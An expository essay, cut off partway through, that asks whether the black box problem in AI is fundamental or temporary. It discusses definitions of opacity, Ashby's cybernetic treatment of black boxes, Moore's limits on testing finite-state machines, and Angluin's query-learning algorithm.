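# Is the black box problem fundamental to science or a temporary technical obstacle in AI?

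## What is a black box, and what is in dispute?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but whose inner workings are hidden or beyond the observer's understanding. In artificial intelligence (AI), the "black box problem" is the difficulty of finding out why a system trained on data, rather than programmed rule by rule, gives the outputs it does. People disagree about what sort of problem this is. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in 1956 that every real object is a black box to whoever studies it. Many AI researchers instead hold that the opacity of their systems is an engineering problem that better tools or designs will remove.

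The lifts in an office building are an everyday black box. A passenger presses a button and sees which of four cars arrives, but she never sees the program that chose it. After a few months she may notice that the left-hand car usually comes first in the morning, without being able to say why. The program may park that car on the ground floor before nine, or the car's doors may close faster. The engineer who wrote the program can say why, so the lifts are not a black box to him.

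*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) illustrates the problem with a program that receives a photograph of a mark on the skin and returns "malignant" or "benign". The doctor sees the photograph and the verdict but gets no reason why one mark counts as malignant and another as benign. She is in the same position as the lift passenger, except that the people who designed the system cannot give her the reason either.

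### Inside a neural network

Most systems of this sort are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic element, the unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a fixed offset, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is the offset, which people usually count among the weights. Units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In an image classifier, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last output is a score for "malignant".

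A network small enough to write out in full has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two units in the middle:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row. The values of h₁ and h₂, which researchers call activations, change with the input. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. With a little effort, a reader can see that h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, and that h₂ is nonzero only when both are 1 and then cancels the count. But someone given only the nine weights and offsets (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0) would have complete information about the network and still have to work out that it computes "one or the other but not both".

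In practice nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers start with random ones and feed in examples whose right answers they know, such as photographs that dermatologists have already labelled. A formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far the output lies from the label. For every weight the training program computes how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

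new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over many examples, and the developers then check the result on photographs that they kept out of training. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers decide on the general form of the network, the learning algorithm and the examples, but typically not the final values of the weights. Hatherley and colleagues note that training is also highly sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples, so nobody can in practice work out the finished model from the data alone.

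The developers can still print out every weight and record every activation for a given photograph, so they can retrace the whole calculation from pixels to output. Why is that not an explanation?

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because they are so large. Boge, a philosopher of science, describes them as nested functions with sometimes hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Reading a hundred billion numbers at one a second would take about 3,200 years. The effect of one weight also depends on the others. The −2 in the small network, for example, matters only when h₂ is on. The most awkward difficulty is that many networks come to represent abstract properties of their training material, and Zednik observes that these representations do not map neatly onto individual weights. A doctor who wants to know whether the verdict rested on the ragged edge of the mark will not find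 a single weight that represents that edge. Developers can typically see the weights, yet they are often the first to ask for further explanation.

### Where opacity comes from

A system can be opaque for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The lift passenger faces at most the first two. A court order or a change of policy can end secrecy, and a programming course can remedy technical illiteracy, but neither reduces scale or complexity.

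United States courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. It is a black box because its makers keep it proprietary. According to Doboszewski and Elder, who draw on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Disclosure would be enough to make it understandable, so COMPAS is not evidence that science must accept black boxes. The dispute is about systems that remain opaque even when they are public and an expert examines them.

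Scientists also sometimes treat a model as a black box on purpose, because its internal details do not matter for the question they are studying. This choice of method does not show whether they could understand those details if they tried.

### Opaque to whom?

The most widely used definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, and has a weaker and a stronger version. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at time t if X does not know at least one of the process's "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

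Both versions define opacity relative to an agent, and the weaker version allows a process to be opaque to that agent at one time and clear later. What counts as "relevant" also varies. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to state. For the skin classifier, a doctor may want to know which features of the photograph mattered, while an engineer tracing a fault may want to know particular activations.

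Under the stronger version, a process can be opaque even if each of its elements is accessible. Anyone can look up any single weight in a network, but no human being can know all the weights together and follow what they jointly compute. This makes the process essentially opaque if every weight counts as relevant, but perhaps not if only a few higher-level facts do.

In this literature, "essential" opacity is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the impossibility it refers to can be read as practical. Humphreys appeals to human limits, arguing that most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can "in practice" reproduce or understand them. Zednik takes this to mean practical impossibility, which depends on time, money and computing power, and infers that better techniques can reduce what is impossible, though perhaps not eliminate it. Humphreys himself allowed that an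 invention can end a case of opacity. He wrote that if mathematicians found exact solutions to a model that scientists can now only simulate step by step, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

Humphreys also thought the situation was new. Before the 1940s, he argued, theoretical science could not automate the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that science has only ever dealt with black boxes, so the two sides may mean different things by the term.

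Missing elements are probably not the whole trouble, either. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) examines whether Humphreys's opacity explains scientists' complaints about machine learning, such as that they cannot accurately predict what a model will output. Beisbart concludes that this opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and is one of several causes. Another is that researchers currently lack informative descriptions of the models at a higher level than the arithmetic. The physicist Steven Weinberg made a similar point about water, in a passage that Humphreys quotes. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass would produce a mountain of tape, but a person who had all of it would still lack the concepts needed to recognise temperature or turbulence in it, and more data of the same kind would not supply them.

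In 2022, Boge added a distinction specific to neural networks. He treats their opacity as having two dimensions, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise as opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it learns. The first concerns how training turned random weights into useful ones, and the second concerns which pattern in the data the trained network uses. Suppose that dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside marks that worry them. A network trained on their photographs might learn to sort pictures by whether they contain a ruler. An investigator could discover this by covering the rulers and watching the accuracy fall, without learning anything about the course of training. A theorist might explain well how a network's layers settle down during training without considering what the pictures show.

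### Predicting, controlling and explaining

People who say they "understand" a system may mean that they can predict it, control it or explain it, and a person can have some of these abilities without the others. The lift passenger predicts well when she bets on the left-hand car, and she has some control because pressing the button brings a lift, but she cannot explain the lifts' behaviour. An engineer with the full program can explain every movement of the lifts but may still fail to predict which car will come at 9.05, because he does not know who will press which button.

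The gaps between predicting, steering and explaining a system are wider with neural networks. A developer can change a network's behaviour by training it on more examples without knowing which weights were responsible for the change. A doctor who has seen a thousand of a network's verdicts may guess the next one correctly without knowing what produced it. Being able to predict or steer a model is therefore only weak evidence that people can explain it, and they may still be able to use a model they cannot explain.

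The word "explain" is ambiguous. Zednik accepts explanations of the same system in terms of its hardware, mathematics or goals as equally legitimate, though not all of them will be useful to a given person. Anyone who claims that a network is or is not explainable should specify the question, who is asking it, and how accurate an answer that person needs.

### What "fundamental" and "temporary" could mean

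Calling the black box problem fundamental can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The *limited access* reading, which is the closest to Ashby's, is that every observer knows every object only through a finite number of interactions with it, and that opening the object reveals more parts that must be studied the same way. This applies to lifts, livers and neural networks alike. It sets no limit on how much a particular investigation will find out, so it is compatible with engineers understanding lifts perfectly well.

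*Undiscoverable facts.* Some facts about a system are impossible for any observer to establish, in any amount of time. This might be because two different mechanisms would produce exactly the same evidence, or because no general procedure can answer every question of that type. This claim is stronger than Humphreys's essential opacity, which concerns only one kind of agent. It also depends on which evidence is allowed, since two mechanisms that agree on every output may have visibly different internals.

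*Explanations too long to grasp.* A correct explanation exists, but even the shortest one is too long for a person to grasp. This claim depends on human capacities and on how accurate the explanation must be, since a rougher one may be much shorter. Humphreys's essential opacity comes closest to this reading.

*Explanations too hard to find.* A short explanation exists that a person could read in an afternoon, but finding it would take more computation than anyone can carry out.

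Each of the last three readings can be a claim about networks in general or about a particular network. Even if no method can explain every possible network, one could still explain all the networks anyone cares about, so a proof of the general claim would not show that this skin classifier can't be explained.

Opacity is temporary, for a given kind of system and observer, if people could realistically develop tools or designs that would remove it. Zednik separates attempts to *solve* the problem, by analysing a system after its developers have built it, from attempts to *avoid* it, by changing machine learning methods so that systems do not become opaque in the first place. Avoiding the problem could work even if solving it failed. Nobody would then ever explain today's networks, but people would stop using them if the transparent replacements worked well enough.

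Only some of these positions exclude each other. Limited access is compatible with either bet, so Ashby and an optimistic engineer could both be right. If the shortest explanations of present networks are too long to grasp, tools will not produce an explanation that is both accurate and readable, though new designs still might. A slow search for explanations would stop the toolmakers only until someone found a faster method, unless the problem itself makes every method slow. If some facts are undiscoverable, no tool could answer questions that depend on them, but a doctor asking about a patient's skin may never need to ask such a question.

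## What did Ashby claim about black boxes?

Ashby made his case in chapter 6 of his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He begins with an electrical engineer who has a sealed box with input and output terminals. The engineer can apply any voltage he likes to the inputs and read what he can at the outputs, and from this he has to work out as much as possible about the contents.

In one of Ashby's examples, a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, and someone had to decide whether to send it back for repair or scrap it without looking inside. In another, telephone engineers ran tests in the middle of working machinery that they did not want to dismantle without good reason. Ashby saw the same problem in medicine, psychology and the home. A clinician tests a patient with brain damage and aphasia (a loss of language) and tries to infer something about the mechanisms involved from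 what the patient says. A psychologist does much the same with a rat in a maze. A child who wants to open a door has to learn how moving the handle moves the latch without seeing the parts that connect them.

These boxes are shut for different reasons. Someone might have opened the bomb-sight with a screwdriver, and engineers could have taken the telephone machinery apart if they had enough reason to, but nobody in 1956 could watch a patient's brain produce a sentence. Ashby did not sort his cases this way, because he was asking how an experimenter should proceed with a shut box, which properties of its contents are discoverable and which are "fundamentally not discoverable", and which methods are efficient. He noted that most experimenters regard a casing as a nuisance that delays the answer to "what is in this Box?", but wrote that studying his questions requires accepting the casing, "at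 least temporarily". He treated the casing as a working assumption and did not claim that it can never come off.

### From a protocol to a table

Ashby starts by assuming nothing about the box, which might have fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter can prod it, shine a light on it, photograph it or take its temperature. There are indefinitely many ways to act on any real object and indefinitely many things to measure, so the experimenter must choose some of each, at least provisionally. Ashby pictures the chosen inputs as a row of levers and the chosen outputs as a row of dials, with the experimenter in front of them like a ship's engineer working the engines from a control desk.

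He then writes down the positions of the levers and dials at each moment, in a record Ashby calls a protocol. In the protocol for the flying-saucer box, the experimenter did nothing at 11.18, and the box hummed at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushed a switch marked K, and the note rose to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally pressed a button marked "!", and the box became 20°C hotter. Ashby says that if the experimenter really knows nothing about the box, he may as well throw dice to choose what to try next, because no fact yet favours any other method. Someone who has studied similar boxes can often do better.

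The main worked example has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The protocol has 17 readings, each giving the input and the output at one moment. Here they are in order, with a new row whenever the experimenter changes the input:

| Readings | Input | Outputs, in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | α | g, j, f, f, f |
| 6 to 8 | β | f, h, h |
| 9 and 10 | α | h, j |
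| 11 | β | f |
| 12 | α | h |
| 13 and 14 | β | j, f |
| 15 | α | h |
| 16 | β | j |
| 17 | α | f |

The output is g in reading 1 and j in reading 2, so under input α the box went from g to j. It is f in reading 6 and h in reading 7, so under input β the box went from f to h. The 17 readings contain 16 such steps. Sorted by input and starting output, they give this table:

| Input | From f | From g | From h | From j |
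| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | (never seen) | h, h | f, f |

The letters in each cell agree, so whenever the input and the present output were the same, the next output was too. Ashby calls such a box determinate. The experimenter can now reduce each cell to a single letter, which gives the box's canonical representation, and use it to predict what the box will do. If the dial is at f and he sets the levers to β and then α, it should go to h and then to j. After that it should return to f whichever input he chooses.

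The table is only as reliable as the record behind it, and the entry for g under α rests on a single observation. Ashby therefore has the experimenter state only that the pattern held throughout the protocol. He also requires the experimenter to use no "borrowed" knowledge and to accept the results even if they conflict with what he or anyone else expected.

Some records fail the test. In one of Ashby's exercises, a system with a single input state gives the outputs D G A H C L H C L H C F C. The state C leads to L twice and then to F, so the system is not determinate. The experimenter can then look for a missing variable. A chemist, for instance, may find that a reaction behaves erratically until she takes traces of chloride into account. Ashby thought that much research consists of such searches, and he counted the enlarged set of variables as a new box. The experimenter can also give up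 on predicting single steps and see whether averages over long stretches are predictable.

### The state that never comes back

The box in the worked example began at g and left it at once. The experimenter has since tried both inputs from f, h and j, and all six combinations lead to f, h or j. If the box is determinate, no setting of the levers will return it to g, and Ashby calls such a state inaccessible.

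This has an odd consequence for the empty cell. What would the box have done from g under β? The question presumably has a definite answer, but the experimenter missed his only chance to find it. (When Ashby prints the table again two pages later, the empty cell contains an f. The 17 readings do not support that entry, but g is still missing from every cell.)

Ashby thought that inaccessible states were very common in practice. His most dramatic example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes while people are investigating it. Another is an animal that learns, since nothing the experimenter does will make a trained rat naive again. Psychologists can use another untrained rat, because they are usually studying the species. An experimenter with only one box can add new inputs and hope that one of them leads back to g. Neural networks are easier in this respect, because developers can save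 the weights before an experiment and reload them afterwards.

### What Ashby deduced from this

Ashby then makes what he calls a "fundamental deduction", that everything anyone can learn from a black box with given inputs and outputs is a re-coding of the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". This follows because the experimenter's only data are the sequence of input and output states. He can turn the sequence into a table, a graph or a set of averages, but each of these rearranges what was already in the record.

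The deduction limits only what people can learn from the box itself, and they may know more about it from other sources. A technician who has taken apart fifty bomb-sights of the same model can make a good guess about what is in the sealed one without using its protocol. Ashby leaves room for this when he says that experience with similar boxes can help an experimenter choose his tests. Scientists rarely know as little as the man with the flying-saucer box, so his case probably makes the limit look stricter than it usually is.

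### What behaviour leaves open

Ashby's answer to whether the experimenter can at least work out the wiring relies on a result about networks of relays by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A relay is a switch operated by an electric current. When current energises relay X, it closes a contact called x and opens another called x̄. Relay Y does the same with contacts y and ȳ. Suppose an engineer wants a circuit that conducts only when both relays are energised. The obvious design puts x and y one after the other on a single wire.

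Another design puts x first and then splits the wire into two branches, with x̄ on one and y on the other. If X is energised, x is closed and x̄ is open, so current gets through only if y is closed. If X is not energised, x is open and no current gets through. So the two circuits behave identically, and the engineer could add redundant contacts for ever without changing the behaviour. Shannon had shown that an indefinitely large number of networks can produce any given behaviour. Ashby concludes that behaviour "does not specify the connexions uniquely".

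Even "the wiring" is ambiguous until someone chooses what to measure. Tracing electric currents through a radio set reveals one pattern of connections, while pushing on the parts to see what moves reveals another. The patterns differ because an insulator, for example, holds two parts firmly together without connecting them electrically.

Unlike the two relay circuits, many boxes can be told apart by their behaviour. In another exercise, two boxes that look the same have lost their labels. The experimenter sets a number α and reads a number x. In box I the next reading is x + 1 − α, and in box II it is (1 + α)x − 2 + α. With α at 0, the reading on box I rises by 1 and the reading on box II falls by 2, so a single step is enough to identify them.

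Ashby states exactly how much behaviour settles. The canonical representation, he says, identifies the mechanism "up to an isomorphism". Two systems are isomorphic if someone can match their states one to one so that they behave identically. His main example is a pair of machines. In the mechanical one, the experimenter turns an axle, which pulls through a spring on a heavy wheel, and the wheel turns in a trough of liquid that slows it down. In the electrical one, he sets a voltage across a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. Both obey an equation of the same form:

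a · d²z/dt² + b · dz/dt + c · z = w

Here *w* is the input, suitably scaled, and *z* is the output. For the wheel, *a* is its inertia, *b* the friction of the liquid and *c* the stiffness of the spring. For the circuit, *a* is the inductance of the coil, *b* the resistance, and *c* one divided by the capacitance. If an engineer matches these numbers and starts both machines from rest, any sequence of inputs will produce the same outputs from each. Ashby wrote that if their middles were covered, an infinite number of tests would not tell them apart. He also thought this very useful, since an engineer who cannot test the wheel, perhaps because nobody has built it yet, can build the circuit and measure its output instead.

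The formal definition works on tables. Ashby gives two machines, M and N:

| M | From a | From b | From c | From d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | a | c | d | c |
| β | b | a | d | c |

| N | From g | From h | From j | From k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ | k | j | h | g |
| ε | k | h | g | g |

M and N look unrelated, but the table for N becomes the table for M if δ is replaced with β, ε with α, g with c, h with a, j with b and k with d. For example, N goes from j to g under ε, which becomes a step from b to c under α, as in M.

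An isomorphism can even change the answer to whether a machine's parts affect one another. In one of Ashby's examples, the next values of two quantities, x′ and y′, each depend on both of the present values:

x′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y
y′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x

Now let u be the difference x − y and v the sum x + y. Subtracting the second line from the first gives u′ = −u, and adding them gives v′ = v + v². Neither u nor v affects the other, so the box's behaviour fits both a description in which its two parts interact and one in which they don't. Ashby points out that to make this change, the experimenter needs some apparatus to turn the two readings into a sum and a difference. If he may only rename the dials, the pattern of which quantity affects which stays the same.

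Someone who can use only a particular set of dials therefore cannot discover some facts about a mechanism, however long they test it. But anyone who lifts the covers can see whether there is a flywheel or a coil of wire inside.

### Simplifications that still work

So far the experimenter has recorded every state he can distinguish, but he has no hope of doing this with a brain or an economy. Ashby wrote that nobody had yet studied a biological system in its full complexity, or was likely to for a very long time. A biologist who watches a bird build a nest, for example, ignores what the bird's nerve cells are doing. Can a scientist work properly with such half-truths?

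Ashby thought so, provided that the simplification is a homomorphism, which merges some of a system's states but keeps its behaviour lawful. He gives a machine with five states and no changes of input:

| Present state | a | b | c | d | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next state | e | b | a | b | e |

Suppose an observer cannot tell a from d, or b from e, so she sees only three states: K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). In her records, K always leads to M, L always leads to K, and M stays at M. She has lost some detail, but she can still predict every step of the machine she sees. A second observer lumps a, b and c together as P, and d and e as Q. He finds that P sometimes leads to Q and sometimes stays at P, because he cannot see whether the machine was at a. The machine looks erratic to him, although it follows the same laws as before.

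Good simplifications may be scarce. In one exercise, Ashby asks for every workable simplification of a four-state machine in which a and b both lead to b, c leads to d, and d leads to c. Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, but only six of these groupings leave a predictable machine. The six include the grouping that merges nothing and the one that merges everything, which lets an observer report only that the machine persists.

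Between those extremes, a person can know very little about a system and still have no gaps in what she knows. Someone who has learned only that an odd number times an odd number is odd, and that every other combination is even, knows a tiny part of the truth about multiplication, but her rule covers every pair of whole numbers. Someone who has learned only the products of 2 and 4 can't use them to look up 4 × 8. Ashby advised anyone studying a very large system to give up hope of knowing the whole and look for partial knowledge that, like the odd-even rule, is "complete within itself" and that is good enough for their practical purpose.

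Bridge builders already do this when they treat girders as units and ignore the atoms in them. Ashby adds that the nature of girders happens to permit it. He shows what a good simplification must be like, but leaves open whether a given system has one small enough to be useful. His argument therefore does not show that a neural network can be simplified in the same way.

Different simplifications of the same object can also lead to statements that seem to conflict. Ashby describes a machine in which h and k alternate for ever, l and j alternate for ever, and m leads to l. An observer who can distinguish all five states reports that the machine always ends up in a cycle. Another observer, who can tell only whether the machine is at m, reports that it leaves m and then stops changing. Each report is true of what that observer can see. Ashby concludes from cases like this that science is not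 immediately concerned with what a system "really" is, but with co-ordinating what different observers have found.

That conclusion is a philosophical view that goes further than Ashby's examples require. Someone who believes that a network has one true mechanism could reject the conclusion and still accept everything Ashby proves about tables and relabelling.

### Are all real objects black boxes?

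Ashby argues that even a bicycle has workings we cannot see. "We delude ourselves" if we think every link between the pedals and the wheel is visible, because the ultimate links are the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. A child can still become a competent rider knowing only that pressing on the pedals makes the wheels go round.

Ashby then makes his most general claim, that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes" and that people have been dealing with black boxes all their lives. This goes further than saying that black boxes behave somewhat like real objects. He sees the theory of the black box as the theory of real objects, with special attention to what information the observer gets from them and how.

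The bicycle example supports only a weak claim. A mechanic can explain why the back wheel turns, find out why the chain slips and mend it without any theory of the forces between atoms. By Ashby's own standard, her knowledge is partial but complete for her purpose. The bicycle is a black box to her only in the sense that there are things about it she does not know. It is hard to deny that everything is a black box in this sense, but that does not help anyone decide whether a program for classifying skin marks is harder to explain than a bicycle.

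Ashby also thought that complicated wholes could be understood through their parts. If an experimenter has the canonical representation of each of several boxes and knows how they connect, she can predict what the whole assembly will do. He thought that people speak of "emergent" properties when they know too little about the parts. For example, ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but they combine to form a solid. This is surprising to someone who knows only that they are gases, but he argued that someone with complete knowledge of both could predict it.

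A neural network meets Ashby's condition unusually well, since its developers know every unit and connection. But Ashby says only that someone who knows all the parts can predict what the system will do, and explaining its behavior may require more.

He also warns against expecting the parts to resemble the whole. Chemists spent years looking for what made the rubber molecule contract, and found that a single molecule has no tendency to contract. Stretched rubber shortens because its molecules jostle one another out of line. Ashby compares this to a fifty-foot rope laid out straight on a crowded beach. After a few minutes, its ends will be closer together. A researcher who searches for one weight that represents "ragged edge" may be making the chemists' mistake.

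The claim that Ashby called the black box problem "basic" to science is a paraphrase, as he does not use that wording in chapter 6. His closest remark is that people investigate every system, "fundamentally", by collecting a long protocol. *General Systems Theory as a New Discipline* (reprinted in 1991) is the text of an address he gave on 27 December 1955, according to Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999). It introduces the new field as a sign that science was "at last giving serious attention to systems that are intrinsically complex". "Basic" fairly describes how widely he applied the idea of the black box, but it is misleading if it suggests an obstacle that was holding science back, because he presented the black box mainly as a way of working.

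### Two observers and a "memory"

In the chapter, Ashby twice states the limit on what an experimenter can learn, each time for given inputs and outputs. By his definition, an experimenter who adds a dial has a new box, with a new protocol and a new limit. In a passage available in the online essay *Von Foerster's ideas*, he writes that any physical thing has infinitely many variables, so an observer could define infinitely many different systems on it. A developer who records a network's activations as well as its verdicts has added dials in this sense. She is no longer limited to what the verdicts alone would reveal, but she can still learn only what the larger record contains.

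Leaving a single variable unobserved can make a great difference. Ashby imagines a box with two parts, A and Z, which affect each other, and one input that affects both. Part A shows a distinctive behavior, which he calls B, only when the input is at α and Z is in state y. Z is in state y only if the input had a special value, μ, one step earlier.

An observer called One can see both parts. He reports that B appears whenever the input is at α and Z is at y, so he can explain it entirely by the present state of the box, and he says that the box has no memory. An observer called Two cannot see Z. To him the box seems unreliable, because B appears only some of the times that the input is at α. Then he notices in his records that B appears whenever the input goes from μ to α, and at no other time. He can now predict B perfectly, but only by referring to the past, so he says that the box has a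 memory.

Ashby refuses to take sides because the two men are talking about different systems, and only One's includes Z. Two uses "memory" as a substitute for the dial he lacks. More generally, Ashby argues that when an observer can't predict a determinate system because he sees only part of it, he may be able to predict it by taking its history into account. Ashby therefore treats memory as a relation between a system and an observer.

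Ashby would not deny that Z is there whoever looks at it. In another of his examples, closing a switch on a calculating machine magnetises a spot on a tape, and ten minutes later the machine prints a 1 instead of a 2. The spot is a physical trace, and anyone who can read the tape can predict the 1 without knowing about the switch. Ashby's point is that only someone who cannot see the tape needs to mention memory.

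He tells a similar story about a friend's dog, which rushes into a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The visitor cannot understand this until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. Ashby warned against saying that the dog "has" a memory, as it might have a patch of black hair, and then looking for the thing, because people who did so would end up crediting it with very curious properties. He suspected that the brain's apparent foresight and intelligence might look miraculous for the same reason that conjuring does, because the audience cannot see all the variables that matter.

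Observer Two always forecasts correctly without knowing that Z exists. If he had a dial for Z, he and Observer One would no longer disagree, but in Ashby's terms he would be studying a different box.

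## What can tests from outside a system reveal?

Ashby's Observer Two could predict his box perfectly from its history, but he had no guarantee that his rule would still work the next day. In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", published in 1956, the same year as Ashby's book, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore examined whether any amount of testing could provide such a guarantee. (A *Gedankenexperiment* is a thought experiment.) He found that it depends on what the experimenter knows about the machine's size before she starts.

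### Machines with hidden states

Moore wrote about finite-state machines. A machine of this kind is always in one of a fixed number of states. The present state determines the output, and the present state and the next input together determine the next state. Ashby's canonical representation is a table of the same sort, but in his worked example the experimenter could read the state off a dial. Moore's experimenter sees only the output, and several states may share one. This machine has four states, a lamp, and two buttons marked 0 and 1:

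| Present state | Lamp | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose an experimenter has this table and finds the lamp off. The machine must be in A, B or C, and she wants to know which. If she presses 0, A and C both lead to D, and she can no longer find out which of them she started from. If she presses 1, A and B both lead to C, and she loses that distinction instead. If she had already narrowed the possibilities to two, she could tell them apart, because pressing 0 separates B from A and from C, and pressing 1 separates A from C. But she can't try both presses from the same starting state, because she has only one machine and her first press changes its state.

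If the experimenter had two identical machines in the same state, she could press 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The first lamp would be on and the second off if the state was A, both would be off if it was B, and both would be on if it was C. Moore called experiments on one machine "simple" and experiments on several copies "multiple". A reset button works as well as extra copies if the experimenter wants to know how the machine behaves from its starting state.

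### When the machine has a known maximum size

Usually the experimenter has no table and wants to find one. If she can reset the machine and knows that it has at most *n* states, a finite number of tests is enough, because two machines of this size that agree on every sequence of 2*n* − 2 presses also agree on every longer sequence.

To see why, suppose we list the states of both machines together, at most 2*n* in all, and group them by whether the lamp is on or off. If they all fall into one group, no test can distinguish any of them. Otherwise there are two groups, and we split any group in which pressing the same button takes some states to one group and some to another. This separates states that one more press can tell apart. We repeat until a round produces no split, after which no later round can, because it would start from the same groups. Each round that produces a split adds at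 least one group, and there can never be more than 2*n* groups, so at most 2*n* − 2 rounds produce a split. States that are still together at the end will always behave alike.

A machine with two buttons, one lamp and three states has 5,832 possible tables, but there are only 16 sequences of four presses. An experimenter who tries all 16, resetting the machine each time and noting the lamp at every step, can rule out every table that would ever behave differently from the machine. She can then predict the lamp after any sequence of presses, though she still won't know how the machine is wired or whether it contains duplicate states that don't affect its behaviour.

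### When it does not

Moore also proved that without a limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can identify a machine. After any set of tests on a machine, the longest of which used *k* presses, someone can build a second machine that would give the same results in those tests but eventually behave differently. The second machine contains *k* + 2 copies of the original table. Each press takes it to the state that the original would have reached, but in the next copy, until it reaches the last copy and stays there. Its lamp does what the original lamp would do in every copy except the last, where it does the opposite.

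The impostor passes every test and then goes wrong at press *k* + 1. If the original had three states and the longest test was 1,000 presses, the impostor needs 3,006 states. A longer test can expose it, but a different impostor would pass that test too. Ordinary software can work the same way, as when a free trial behaves exactly like the full version for thirty days and then stops.

*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) gives a physical reason why every experimenter's protocol is finite. Recording one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, and an observer has a finite supply of energy. Moore proved that infinitely many machines fit the results of any finite protocol, so the tests cannot establish a limit on the machine's size. Knowing that limit would make the tests conclusive, but the experimenter has to get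 it from another source.

An experimenter may be able to set a limit on the number of states a device can have by finding out how much memory it has. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking Moore's unlimited case never arises with one. But a chip with a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. The experimenter would know that some finite set of tests would be enough, but that it would be too large for anyone to carry out.

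### A code with 40 digits

Even a small machine can be practically impossible to test from outside. Suppose a box has two buttons and a lamp that lights only if the first 40 presses after a reset match a particular code. The box needs only 42 states: one for each number of correct presses so far, from 0 to 40, and one for when a mistake has occurred.

If the experimenter knows only that there are at most 42 states, then following Moore's argument, she would try every sequence of 82 presses. At 1,000 sequences a second, this would take about 150 trillion years. If she also knows that the box is a lock with a 40-digit binary code, she has only 2⁴⁰ codes to try, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all would take about 35 years, and on average she would find the code halfway through. Knowing the type of machine saves her nearly all the work, but the search still takes too long to be practical.

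Choosing codes cleverly won't help her, because trying a wrong code rules out only that code. Suppose she gives up after a million tries and reports that the lamp never lights. Her report is correct for all but one of the 1.1 trillion codes, and she had less than a one-in-a-million chance of trying the exception.

The search is shorter if the box instead looks at the last 40 presses, regardless of when it was last reset. The experimenter can then press one long sequence in which every 40-digit pattern appears once, overlapping with its neighbours, rather than enter 40 fresh digits for each code. At the same rate of pressing, this cuts the work from 35 years to about ten and a half months. But each extra digit doubles the work, so a designer can undo that reduction by adding six digits to the code.

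A second lamp that lit up as soon as the experimenter pressed a wrong digit would help far more, because she could then find the code one digit at a time. She would learn the right digit from each wrong guess, since there are only two possible digits, so she would need at most 41 attempts. The machine would have the same number of states and the same code length. The only difference would be that she could see at each step whether it had reached the "mistake" state.

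### Learning with a teacher

Moore's tests are exhaustive, and an experimenter can do much better by choosing each test based on the results of earlier ones. The best-known way to do this is L*, an algorithm by the computer scientist Dana Angluin. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced a setting in which a learner may ask two types of question. In a membership query, which is an ordinary test, the learner resets the machine, presses a sequence of buttons and checks whether the lamp is on at the end. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete table and asks whether it matches the machine. A teacher, who knows the machine, replies either "yes" or with a counterexample, a sequence for which the table gives the wrong answer.

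The learner keeps two lists. The access list contains sequences that lead from the reset to states she knows to be different. The test list contains sequences that she uses to tell states apart. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* set out the procedure in a version that includes a later improvement to the fourth step:

1. Put the empty sequence, which means pressing nothing, on both lists.
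2. From each state on the access list, press each button once and apply all the tests to the state that results. If it responds differently from every state on the list, add it. Continue until there is nothing to add.
3. Every press from a listed state now leads to something that looks like a listed state. Write this down as a table and ask whether it is right.
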